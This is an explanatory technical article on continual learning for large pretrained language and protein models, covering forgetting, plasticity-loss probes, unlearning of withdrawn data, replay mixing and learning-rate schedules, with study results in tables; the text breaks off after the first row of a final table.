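# Continual learning methods for large pretrained models: gradient ascent, random-label learning, hare and tortoise, and shrink and perturb

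## What goes wrong when a pretrained model keeps training

Continual learning means updating a trained model as new data arrive, instead of training a new one from scratch. Researchers have studied it for decades, mostly on small image classifiers. It has become a practical concern with large pretrained models, such as those behind chatbots, because their first round of training (pretraining, on a huge, general dataset) costs so much that few developers want to repeat it often. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. After training stops, the weights stay fixed while the data keep changing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the documentation for one such model, lists a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 but notes that the cutoff may be January 2025 in some domains.

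The most thorough way to update a model is joint training, which means training a new model on all the data collected so far. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) did this with web text. They trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of data, using 1.16 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. A single model that they updated monthly reached comparable quality with 440 billion tokens, once they had found a good training recipe.

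Suppose a laboratory trained a protein language model last year on UniProt, a public database of protein sequences. Such a model treats the amino acids in a protein as letters and learns which sequences are plausible. UniProt has now published this year's version. Biologists deposit millions of new sequences every year, while curators and automated filters remove millions of others, as Patil, Malviya and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoPeP*. The laboratory wants the model to learn the new sequences, retain what it learned about those that remain, and stop relying on those that were removed. It could keep training the model on the new data with the original objective, which researchers call continual pretraining. This can fall short of all three goals, for different reasons.

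### The data stream and how to score a model on it

A data stream is a sequence of datasets, $D_1, D_2, \ldots, D_T$, that arrive one after another. We call each dataset a release, though many papers call it a "task". Training on release $t+1$ starts from the weights obtained after training on release $t$, which is called a warm start. Sequential training does this and nothing more, and it is the naive baseline for every method in this field.

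Li and colleagues built their stream from 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained on 110 billion tokens from the first release and divided the remaining tokens equally among the other 113, which in their smaller runs came to just under a billion each. Protein data is released yearly, and sequences that were already in the 2022 version make up 64% of the 2024 version. With that much overlap, plain sequential training already repeats some old data, so forgetting should be milder.

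The usual score on such a stream is the training loss itself, measured on held-out data that the model never trained on. For each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible token in that position. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually occurred, and the average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

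$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid \text{context}_i)\right)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, the average is 1.21, and the perplexity is about 3.4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 3.4 equally likely options. If an update on newer text then lowers the last probability from 1/8 to 1/32 and leaves the others alone, the average loss rises to 1.56 and the perplexity to 4.8. For proteins, a model that guessed evenly among the 20 standard amino acids would have a perplexity of 20, and the model that Patil and colleagues used has one of about 5.4. A small change in loss changes perplexity by about the same fraction, so a loss that is 0.08 higher means a perplexity about 8% higher.

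### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) traces the observation to McCloskey and Cohen, who described it in 1989 as catastrophic interference. Ordinary training can cause it because each step changes the weights to lower the loss on the current batch, and those same weights hold what the model learned before. If the batch contains no old data, the step does not correct for any rise in the loss on old data.

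Continued training on web text does moderate damage. Li and colleagues compared a one-billion-parameter model, updated month after month, with a joint model trained on all 114 months for the same total number of tokens. The updated model's perplexity was on average 2.6% higher than the joint model's on the month just seen. On earlier months it was 8% higher, and severe forgetting set in after a few years of updates. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for an 8% increase and fits better when the data change abruptly. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a developer fine-tunes a language model on one distinct task after another, performance on the earlier tasks can drop sharply.

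A higher loss on old data also does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* cites evidence that, in much of what is measured as forgetting, the information may still be in the weights but the usual prompt no longer brings it out. In the web experiments, Li and colleagues scored their models only on proper nouns in Wikipedia passages, a rough proxy for facts. Models that had never revisited old data still did well, even on facts that had not changed for years. They suggest that loss over all tokens also reflects things like shifts in page formatting, which would matter to few users.

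### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a model's ability to learn new data well within a fixed training budget. A model can lose plasticity without forgetting what it has already learned. It then learns new data more slowly or less completely than it once did.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-style models of eight sizes on eight languages in rotation, with five billion tokens of each language at a time. After every full cycle, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle. Training on the other languages helped the larger models for a while. The 83-million-parameter model began to decline only after the seventh cycle, when it had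 processed 280 billion tokens. The largest model, with 314 million parameters, improved by more than 1.5% before it also began to decline.

Larger models therefore start to decline later, but the delay grows more slowly than the parameter count. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also saw plasticity loss when they mixed the languages together from the start, so abrupt changes in the data are not necessary to cause it. They examined several possible causes inside the networks (growing weights, inactive units, and attention heads that had stopped doing useful work) and found none that explained the effect. All of these models are tiny compared with commercial ones. Nobody has tested whether the trend extends to models a thousand times larger, so it is unknown whether such a model would start to decline within its working life.

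### Withdrawn data that stay in the weights

Deleting a record from a dataset keeps it out of future training batches but does not undo the changes it has already made to the weights. Later training may happen to overwrite those changes, but the sequential training objective has no term for removing them.

The amount of data withdrawn can be large. In June 2025, UniProt announced in *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) a reorganisation that would shrink its main database by as much as 43% by the first release of 2026. Most of the entries it planned to remove were accurate, but UniProt wanted to keep a few representative protein sets per species instead of many near-duplicates, and it moved the rest to an archive. Other removals correct errors, such as pseudogenes, which are stretches of DNA that resemble genes but produce no working protein. A method that erases everything withdrawn treats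 duplicates and errors the same way, even though a model has little to gain from unlearning an accurate sequence because the database held too many like it.

Retracted scientific papers are a clearer case, because journals announce retractions. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models described between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. Many answers only noted that the abstract contained no retraction notice, so the test is better evidence that the models fail to warn about retractions than that they treat the findings as true. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, asked about the claims themselves. OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, gave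 the retracted paper's answer word for word to more than four in five of their questions. This figure somewhat overstates the model's recall, because they had used the same model to screen the questions.

### Why a cure for one problem can worsen another

Stability is a model's retention of earlier performance, and plasticity is its ability to learn. The two conflict because they depend on the same weights, so limiting how much the weights change to protect old knowledge also makes it harder to learn new knowledge. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity trade-off, or dilemma.

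On the web stream, Li and colleagues tried giving half of each month's token budget to older months. This shrank the one-billion-parameter model's gap to the joint model from 8% to 2.8% on earlier data, but widened it from 2.6% to 4.3% on current data. They also tried giving every month seen so far an equal share, which by the end of the stream left less than 1% of the budget for the newest month. The gap on earlier data barely shrank further, to 2.6%, and the gap on current data grew to 7.5%.

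Attempts to restore plasticity run into the same conflict. A common approach moves the weights part of the way back towards their state before training. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this as difficult to tune, because moving the weights too little does little for plasticity and moving them too far erases useful knowledge.

Removing withdrawn data is no safer. Paul and colleagues trained OLMo 3 to get questions about retracted claims wrong while keeping its other answers. Exact answers to those questions fell from 88% to 45%, but exact answers to reworded questions about the same claims fell only from 85% to 78%, so the training had mostly suppressed answers to the original wording. A different unlearning method, used on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, cut exact answers to the reworded questions from 76% to 13%, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice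 exam, dropped from 65% to 51%.

Revisiting stored data can reduce forgetting, but if the data include records that have since been withdrawn, the model learns those records again. Joint training has the same flaw, which is how Patil and colleagues explain its poor performance on their protein validation set.

### Which methods address which problem

| Problem | How it shows | Methods aimed at it | Likely side effect |
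|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Loss rises on earlier releases | Replay; limits on weight change | Slower learning of the new release |
| Loss of plasticity | The same training budget buys less improvement on new data | Shrink and perturb; hare and tortoise | Some old knowledge goes as well |
| Withdrawn data in the weights | The model still reproduces, or finds plausible, what the source removed | Gradient ascent; random labels | Damage to knowledge that should stay |

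Replay mixes data from earlier releases into training on the current one. Limits on weight change penalize moving the weights, or just the most important ones, away from their previous values. Shrink and perturb scales down all the weights and adds random noise before training on a new release. Hare and tortoise keeps a slowly moving average of the weights and periodically resets the working copy to that average.

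Gradient ascent and random-label learning are methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove the influence of chosen examples (the forget set) without retraining from scratch. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, where normal training would lower it. Random-label learning trains as usual but replaces the correct answers in the forget set with random ones. Although they are listed here with continual learning methods, both cause forgetting on purpose and offer no protection against catastrophic forgetting, so a developer who wants to keep old knowledge has to add something else. Because forgetting can be intended, *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) separates harmful from beneficial forgetting. It adds that discarding unneeded information can free capacity for new learning.

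### What changes when the old data are still available

Much of the classic research assumed that a learner sees each release of data once and can store almost none of it. Image benchmarks commonly allow 20 saved examples per class, which *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) puts at about 4% of the training data. Under that limit, forgetting is the main problem. Some learners do face this limit, for instance when a licence expires or privacy rules forbid storage.

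A laboratory that pretrains large models usually keeps its data, and Cho and colleagues argue that it has good reason to. Renting a machine with eight A100s, a standard processor for this work, costs over 30 dollars an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than 25 dollars a month. In their image experiments, plain replay with plenty of stored examples beat more elaborate methods while using a fraction of the computation. However, the models learned new classes less well as the number of stored examples grew.

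Part of the explanation is dilution. With a share $\lambda$ of new data, the model trains on the mixture

$$P_{\text{train}} = \lambda P_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{past}}$$

and after ten releases of equal size, pooled in proportion, $\lambda$ is only a tenth. The mixture then looks much like the previous round's, and Cho and colleagues conjecture that the updates shrink and the model makes do with the parameters it already has. But dilution cannot be all of it. When they reset the weights before each task and trained on the full stored data, the model reached a low training loss again. The mixture was the same in both cases, so the trouble must lie at least partly in the starting weights.

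Han and colleagues likewise say that forgetting is the main worry for a learner without its old data, and lost plasticity for a developer who has kept them. Without old data, replay is impossible, and limits on weight change become the main defence against forgetting, provided that the developer estimated which weights mattered while the data were still available. Neither shrink and perturb nor hare and tortoise needs old data. Gradient ascent and random-label learning train on the forget set, so they need the data that someone has withdrawn. A developer who deletes a record as soon as a privacy request arrives can no longer use either method to remove it from the model.

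## How to measure whether a model can still learn

Researchers can test whether a model has lost plasticity by training a copy of it on something unfamiliar and measuring how quickly it learns. They call this a probe. It is a more direct test than the model's score on new data, which may be worse only because the new data is harder.

### The probing procedure

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the following procedure in their multilingual experiments:

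1. Copy the model's weights at some point in training (a checkpoint).
2. Train the copy for a fixed number of tokens on a held-out task, meaning one that never appears in the main data stream.
3. Measure the copy's validation loss at regular intervals, and compute the area under the resulting curve.
4. Discard the copy and continue the main training from the original weights.
5. Repeat with a later checkpoint and compare the areas.

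The area depends on how fast the copy learned as well as on its final loss. Suppose two copies both start at a loss of 5.0 and finish at 3.0. At three evenly spaced points in between, the first has losses of 3.6, 3.2 and 3.05, and the second has losses of 4.2, 3.6 and 3.2. Dividing each area by the length of the probe gives average losses of 3.46 and 3.75. The second copy learned more slowly, so its area is 8% larger even though the final losses are equal.

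The probe used Vietnamese because it was the only Austroasiatic language in the data, so knowing English or Russian should help with it as little as possible. Each probe lasted five billion tokens and included about 100 loss measurements. The optimizer was reset before each task because its running averages of past gradients, left over from the previous language, could have slowed learning even if the weights were fine. Running a probe this long after every cycle of eight languages adds an eighth to the training compute.

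They reported the area after cycle $k$ as a percentage change from the first cycle:

$$100 \times \left(\frac{\text{AUC}_k}{\text{AUC}_1} - 1\right)$$

A positive number means the model learns Vietnamese less efficiently than it did after one cycle. It may still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained model would.

### Why scores on successive releases can mislead

Another method is to track online accuracy, the model's score on each new task while it trains on that task. This needs no extra training, and it works when all the tasks are equally difficult. Some artificial benchmarks ensure this by scrambling the pixels of the same images differently for each task.

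Real data releases differ in difficulty. A month of web pages full of repeated menus and legal notices is easier to predict than a month of varied prose, so a model could lose plasticity while its loss falls. Earlier training also affects the score. A model trained on Russian again after seven other languages may do well because it retains some Russian, even if it has become worse at learning.

A fixed probe removes the differences in difficulty, but its result still depends on what the model learned last. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their smallest model on a single language and then probed it on Vietnamese, its average loss was 3.03 after English and 3.08 after Russian. This 1.7% gap is about as large as the effects they wanted to detect, so they compared probes that followed the same language. When they needed more frequent probes, they used only Chinese, German and Russian,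 which help about equally with Vietnamese.

### Fitting new data and generalizing from it

The probe has to use validation data because plasticity has two parts, and a model can keep the first while losing the second. The first is trainability, the ability to fit new training data. The second is generalizability, the ability to do well on unseen examples after fitting that data.

Ash and Adams showed in 2020 that an image classifier trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it can generalize worse than one trained on everything from the start. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) repeated this with a first round of training that used as little as 10% of the images and replaced up to half of the labels with random ones. They made more passes over smaller subsets so that every network received the same number of updates. They then trained all the networks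 on the full dataset with correct labels.

The table shows final accuracy after the harshest first round, which used 10% of the images and randomized half the labels. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of small images, and Tiny ImageNet has 200.

| Starting point and method | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | Tiny ImageNet, training | Tiny ImageNet, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 99.8% | 83.5% | 98.4% | 43.9% |
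| Warm start | 99.8% | 70.4% | 97.2% | 11.5% |
| Warm start, spectral decoupling | 99.7% | 70.5% | 99.7% | 11.8% |
| Warm start, ReDo | 99.8% | 68.2% | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Warm start, L2 regularization | 99.0% | 73.5% | 92.5% | 22.1% |
| Warm start, data augmentation | 99.3% | 84.0% | 96.3% | 22.7% |

The warm-started networks fitted the correct data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only about a quarter that of a network that started from random weights. The small subset and the wrong labels both contributed. Warm starts on 10% of the images with correct labels led to 18% test accuracy, and warm starts on all the images with half the labels random led to 30%.

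Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs, and ReDo, which reinitializes inactive units, are meant to preserve trainability. Spectral decoupling raised training accuracy on Tiny ImageNet above that of the fresh network, but neither method improved test accuracy much, and nor did two other trainability methods. Two ordinary defences against overfitting helped more. These were L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, and data augmentation, which trains on flipped and cropped copies of the images. But augmentation also helped the fresh network, which reached 46.3%, so most of the gap on Tiny ImageNet remained. Moving the weights back towards their initial values helped too, and Lee and colleagues proposed the hare and tortoise algorithm as a gentler kind of reset.

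These conditions are far from those of language model pretraining. The networks spent 1,000 passes memorizing a small dataset in which half the labels were random. A language model usually sees most of its data only once or a few times, so its training and validation loss stay close together. The distinction between the two losses matters more when a release is small and the developer trains on it many times, because a low training loss is then weak evidence of what the model has learned.

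### What the probe found in language models

The changes that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured were small. The 53-million-parameter model, for example, improved by only 0.5% before it began to decline.

One study defined the onset of plasticity loss as the point where the area under the curve is smallest. The model learns Vietnamese best at that point, and it can take much longer to become worse at learning it than it was at the start. The 27-million-parameter model reached its onset after about 80 billion tokens but did not fall back to its first-cycle level until about 320 billion.

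For the experiment that mixed the languages instead of switching between them, they used the three smallest models and probed them every five billion tokens. The smallest again declined first. The 27-million-parameter model fell back to its starting level after 475 billion tokens, later than in the rotation. That comparison is not quite fair, because the starting level was measured after 5 billion tokens on the mixture but after 40 billion in the rotation. The earlier measurement probably set an easier standard to stay above, since the model had trained less.

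### Predicting the onset from model size

To locate each onset more precisely, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues averaged each probe result with its neighbours and took the lowest point. They then fitted a power law to the eight onsets:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

Here $T$ is the number of five-billion-token tasks before the onset, and $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. The embedding table converts tokens into vectors, and its size depends mostly on the vocabulary. The last column below comes from putting each model's size into the formula.

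| Parameters (non-embedding) | Observed onset, in tasks | Onset from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5} \times (10^9)^{0.8269} \approx 1.3\times10^{-5} \times 2.77\times10^{7} \approx 360$$

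tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. A model with seven billion parameters has seven times as many, and $7^{0.8269}$ is about 5, so its onset comes after about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens.

These are rough guesses. The second prediction is for a model 22 times larger than any they trained, and it rests on eight points that scatter widely around the line. If that scatter stays the same at larger sizes, a standard 95% prediction interval runs from about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens for the one-billion-parameter model and from about 2 to 44 trillion for the seven-billion-parameter model. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. They tried a formula in which the onset grows with the logarithm of model size, and it puts the onset for the seven-billion-parameter model at just 0.9 trillion tokens. Its typical error on points left out of the fit was somewhat larger, at 25 tasks against 18 for the power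 law.

Even the claim that larger models bring diminishing returns is tentative. It requires an exponent below 1, because at exactly 1 the onset would grow in proportion to model size. The estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.10, so 1 is less than two standard errors away. Converting tasks to tokens also assumes that the amount of training matters and the number of switches between languages does not. The results on the constant mixture give this assumption some support, but only for the three smallest models.

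The predicted range includes models that people already use. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, and the predicted onset for a model of that size is no more than about 10 trillion.

### Overtraining

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked their extrapolation against an earlier study of larger models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. Later checkpoints were better before fine-tuning, but afterward the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It had dropped to the level of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

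Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It began at about 2.5 trillion tokens in OLMo-1B, while a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no sign of it by 3 trillion. Both results are compatible with the predictions of 1.8 and 9 trillion, but the intervals are so wide that many other results would have been too.

It is also doubtful that overtraining is a loss of plasticity, because much of the damage was to skills the models already had. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining did not lower its score on that task, but the model lost more of its other abilities. To find out why, they pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models pretrained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate (which sets the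 size of each training step). They call this progressive sensitivity. Longer pretraining makes a model both better and more fragile, and past some point the fragility outweighs the improvement.

In practice, developers choose a learning rate to suit the new task. When Springer and colleagues did this for a 30-million-parameter model on six tasks, extended pretraining eventually worsened the model's performance on the new task in only two cases, but worsened its perplexity on general web text in four. This looks more like forgetting than an inability to learn.

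Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, go further and argue that overtrained models are more plastic, in the sense that they learn new features and overwrite old ones too readily. They attribute this to sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. Take a loss of $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$ for a single weight $w$, where $h$ is the sharpness. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

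$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta h)\,w$$

With learning rate $\eta$, the weight approaches the minimum at zero only if the curvature $h$ is less than $2/\eta$. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharp regions, and lowering it, as most developers do towards the end of pretraining, lets the model settle into them. Rofin and colleagues examined two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then reduced it. Estimated sharpness was flat until the reduction and then rose steeply. In one of the models, SmolLM3, the forgetting caused by fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

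In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with one and eight billion parameters, changing only the learning-rate schedule. Without learning-rate decay, the models finished pretraining with validation losses 0.07 and 0.13 higher than the best alternative schedule. After fine-tuning, their average benchmark scores were 0.3 and 1.1 points better than the best alternative. The schedule does affect how well a model adapts, although 0.3 points is a very small gain.

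The learning rate schedule cannot fully explain these results. Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero in all of their small models, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. They also found that large changes to the weights raised the loss more than sharpness alone would predict. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up in each task, so a gradual reduction cannot have caused the decline they measured.

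*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable, both in OLMo on maths problems and in MultiBERT, an older type of language model. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues reproduced the decline when fine-tuning OLMo-1B checkpoints with an abrupt switch from pretraining to instruction data. When they made the switch gradual, or mixed in some pretraining data throughout, performance held steady or improved with longer pretraining. On one of the two instruction datasets, the final checkpoint gave the best result overall. This would be surprising if that checkpoint had lost its ability to learn, and it suggests that the abrupt switch caused much of the decline.

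A developer can distinguish lost plasticity from increased forgetting by testing the probe copy on old data before discarding it. If the copy learns the new task slowly, the model has lost plasticity. If it learns quickly but its loss on old data rises more than in earlier probes, the model has become more prone to forgetting.

### Why no single internal measurement is enough

Because probes take a lot of compute, researchers have looked for warning signs they can compute from the network itself. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested three kinds, and each failed in at least one of their models.

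Average weight size is the simplest measure. Weights tended to grow during training, and large weights could plausibly slow learning because a step of a given size changes them proportionally less. But in the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew for seven cycles while the probe results improved, and in the 106-million-parameter model, they shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after the decline had begun. Weight size may still matter. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, can improve plasticity even though it raises pretraining loss.

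A unit is dormant if its average activity is at most 1% of its layer's average. Dormant units accumulated in the larger models and made up more than 95% of one layer in the 53-million-parameter model. The 12-million-parameter model showed no such increase after its fifth cycle, although it kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese. The definition is also relative, so if a few units become very active, others can count as dormant without any change in their own activity.

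Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head, the component that draws information from earlier tokens, spreads its attention. For a head that gives weight $p_i$ to token $i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues called an attention head lazy if its entropy was above 90% of the maximum, since such a head does little more than average over the text. They called a head collapsed if its entropy was below 10% of the maximum, meaning it attends to very few tokens. Lazy heads became more common before the onset of plasticity loss in the 106-million-parameter model, but only after it in the 12-million-parameter one. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million-parameter model and fell in the 106-million-parameter one, yet both models lost plasticity.

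Networks of different sizes seem to deteriorate in different ways, so a measurement that detects the problem in one can miss it in another. Lee and colleagues compared the test accuracy of image classifiers with weight size, distance from the initial weights, the shares of inactive units and zero gradients, and the number of independent directions in the network's features. None of these measurements correlated strongly and consistently with accuracy across datasets, and only distance from the initial weights showed even a slight trend.

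## Continuing training: replay and the learning-rate schedule

The basic way to update a model is to resume pretraining on the new data release with some old data mixed in. More elaborate methods are worth using only if they outperform this baseline. The developer must choose a learning-rate schedule and how much of each batch comes from earlier releases, and the best choice for each depends on the other.

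### Why a finished model learns slowly

Pretraining usually raises the learning rate quickly from zero to a peak, which researchers call warm-up, and then lowers it along a cosine curve:

$$\eta = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos(\pi s)\right)$$

Here $s$ goes from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end of training. Large early steps move the weights a long way, and small late steps average out the noise from individual batches so that the loss settles. With a peak of 0.0003 and a minimum of 0.00003, the rate is 0.000165 at the halfway point and a tenth of its peak at the end. If a developer continues training at that final rate, the steps are so small that the model may not learn much from the new data before the training budget runs out.

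The obvious remedy is to raise the rate again, or re-warm it, and then let it decay a second time. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English text collection, then continued with either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Keeping the learning rate at its final, minimum value caused the least forgetting, but that model also learned the least German. Re-warming and re-decaying gave the best results on the new data in both cases. The second decay mattered too. On SlimPajama, a model kept at the peak rate after re-warming did worse than one kept at the minimum throughout. The length of the warm-up made no lasting difference.

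Re-warming the learning rate does some damage even when the data stay the same. When Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed the model while still training it on the Pile, its Pile loss rose by as much as 0.1. With the same schedule on SlimPajama, the Pile loss rose by as much as 0.35. Doubling the peak learning rate increased these maximum rises to 0.2 and 0.45. Part of what looks like forgetting after a change of data therefore comes from the larger steps. These steps may do damage because sharpness increases as the learning rate falls, an effect Rofin and colleagues measured.

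### Scheduling repeated updates

A developer who updates a model every month could re-warm and re-decay the learning rate with each update. Li and colleagues tried this with different peak rates on their web stream. The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter model with a total budget of 220 billion tokens. Each number is the gap in loss between this model and one trained jointly on all 114 months.

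| Peak learning rate in each month | Gap on earlier months | Gap on the current month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.197 | 0.083 |
| 0.0003 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| 0.0001 | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| 0.00005 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| 0.00003 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Lowered from month to month | 0.058 | 0.040 |

The peak learning rate that worked best on the current month's data was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the pretraining peak. Higher peaks made the model worse on both new and old data, presumably because a billion tokens a month was too little for it to recover from the disruption. Ibrahim and colleagues could return to the full pretraining peak because each of their updates lasted hundreds of billions of tokens. Li and colleagues suspect that this difference in the size and number of updates explains the conflicting advice.

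They chose the peak learning rate using only the first ten months of data, since a developer cannot tune on data that do not exist yet. In those months, peaks of 0.0001 and 0.00005 produced the same gap of 0.002 on earlier data. The two rates differed only later in the stream, so a short trial can badly underestimate forgetting.

The last row of the table shows what Li and colleagues call an autoregressive schedule. Each month still has its own warm-up and decay, but the peak learning rate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$ in month $t$. This schedule led to the least forgetting of any in the table, but somewhat worse performance on the current month. The result is close to that of a low fixed peak because the peak nearly reaches the minimum after a few dozen months. On a stream with no planned end, such a schedule would make the model less and less able to learn from new data.

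A warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids re-warming altogether:

1. Warm up the learning rate once, then hold it constant.
2. When it is time to publish a model, copy the current checkpoint and decay the rate on the copy over a short final run.
3. Publish the copy, but keep the checkpoint from before the decay.
4. When new data arrive, resume from that checkpoint at the constant rate.

The drawback is that the developer discards the decay run at each update. If every update uses 100 billion tokens and the decay takes another 10 billion, this adds 10% to the training compute. The method also requires the undecayed checkpoint, and most openly released models come with only their final weights.

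Ibrahim and colleagues tested a version of this schedule that lowers the rate from its peak to an intermediate level before holding it constant. They trained on three successive 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama. The final losses were about the same as with repeated cosine decay, and the model recovered immediately at each boundary. However, all three portions came from the same distribution, so the experiment did not test how well the schedule works when the data changes. Li and colleagues tried a related schedule on their web stream, but they re-warmed from the decayed weights each month to keep the number of steps equal. They therefore did not test the return to the earlier checkpoint, which is the main point of the method.

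### Replay and the mixing ratio

A good schedule limits forgetting, but the model still needs replay to learn from old data. If a share $\lambda$ of the training data is new, the replay share is $1-\lambda$. Most studies keep the total number of tokens fixed, so 5% replay in a 100-billion-token update means 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

On a long stream, the developer also has to decide how $\lambda$ changes. With a budget of one billion tokens a month, one rule always gives half of it to new data and divides the rest equally among all earlier months. Another gives every month so far an equal share, so $\lambda = 1/t$.

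| Tokens used in one update | Fixed half for new data | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2: new data | 500 million | 500 million |
| Month 2: data from month 1 | 500 million | 500 million |
| Month 100: new data | 500 million | 10 million |
| Month 100: data from each earlier month | about 5 million | 10 million |

Both rules give the same split in month 2, but by month 100 the fixed half gives new data 50 times as many tokens as equal shares do. Equal shares also give older months more training in total, because they appear in more updates. By the end of month 100, the model has trained on about 708 million tokens from month 50, which has appeared in 51 updates, and on only 10 million from month 100. With the fixed half, the totals are about 849 million and 500 million.

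A small amount of replay can help a lot. Ibrahim and colleagues started with a model whose loss on the Pile was 2.17 and measured the following losses after each update.

| Replay share | English update: Pile | English update: SlimPajama | German update: Pile | German update: German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
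| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Joint training from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

In the English update, 1% replay removed two-thirds of the forgetting without measurably hurting performance on the new data. The switch to German caused five times as much forgetting, and reducing it took more replay. With 50% replay, losses on both the old data and the new German data were slightly lower than with joint training, although the model saw 100 billion fewer German tokens.

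The recipe also worked at ten billion parameters, where 5% replay cut the Pile loss after the English update from 1.98 to 1.79 and left the SlimPajama loss at 2.00. Joint training reached a Pile loss of 1.72. Average benchmark scores were nearly equal, at 47.7% and 48.0%. But on the MMLU exam, where guessing would give 25%, the updated model scored 29% and the jointly trained model 38%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training data explains this gap. They trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much of the gap was due to chance.

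### Results from 114 months of web text

Li and colleagues tested continued training over a hundred updates, a much longer stream than two datasets. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 220 billion tokens and three-billion-parameter models on 220 or 440 billion.

The table compares the updated models that used 440 billion tokens with a series of seven models trained from scratch. The seven models here have three billion parameters, with data cutoffs in every second year from 2013 to 2023 and in 2024. Each was trained on as many tokens as an updated model that used 220 billion tokens in total had seen by the same date. At any point in the stream, the comparison uses the most recent model in the series. Negative numbers mean a lower loss than the joint model of July 2024, the last of the seven. The final column gives the last model's average score on 22 general language tasks.

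| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay every month | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 | 49.6% |
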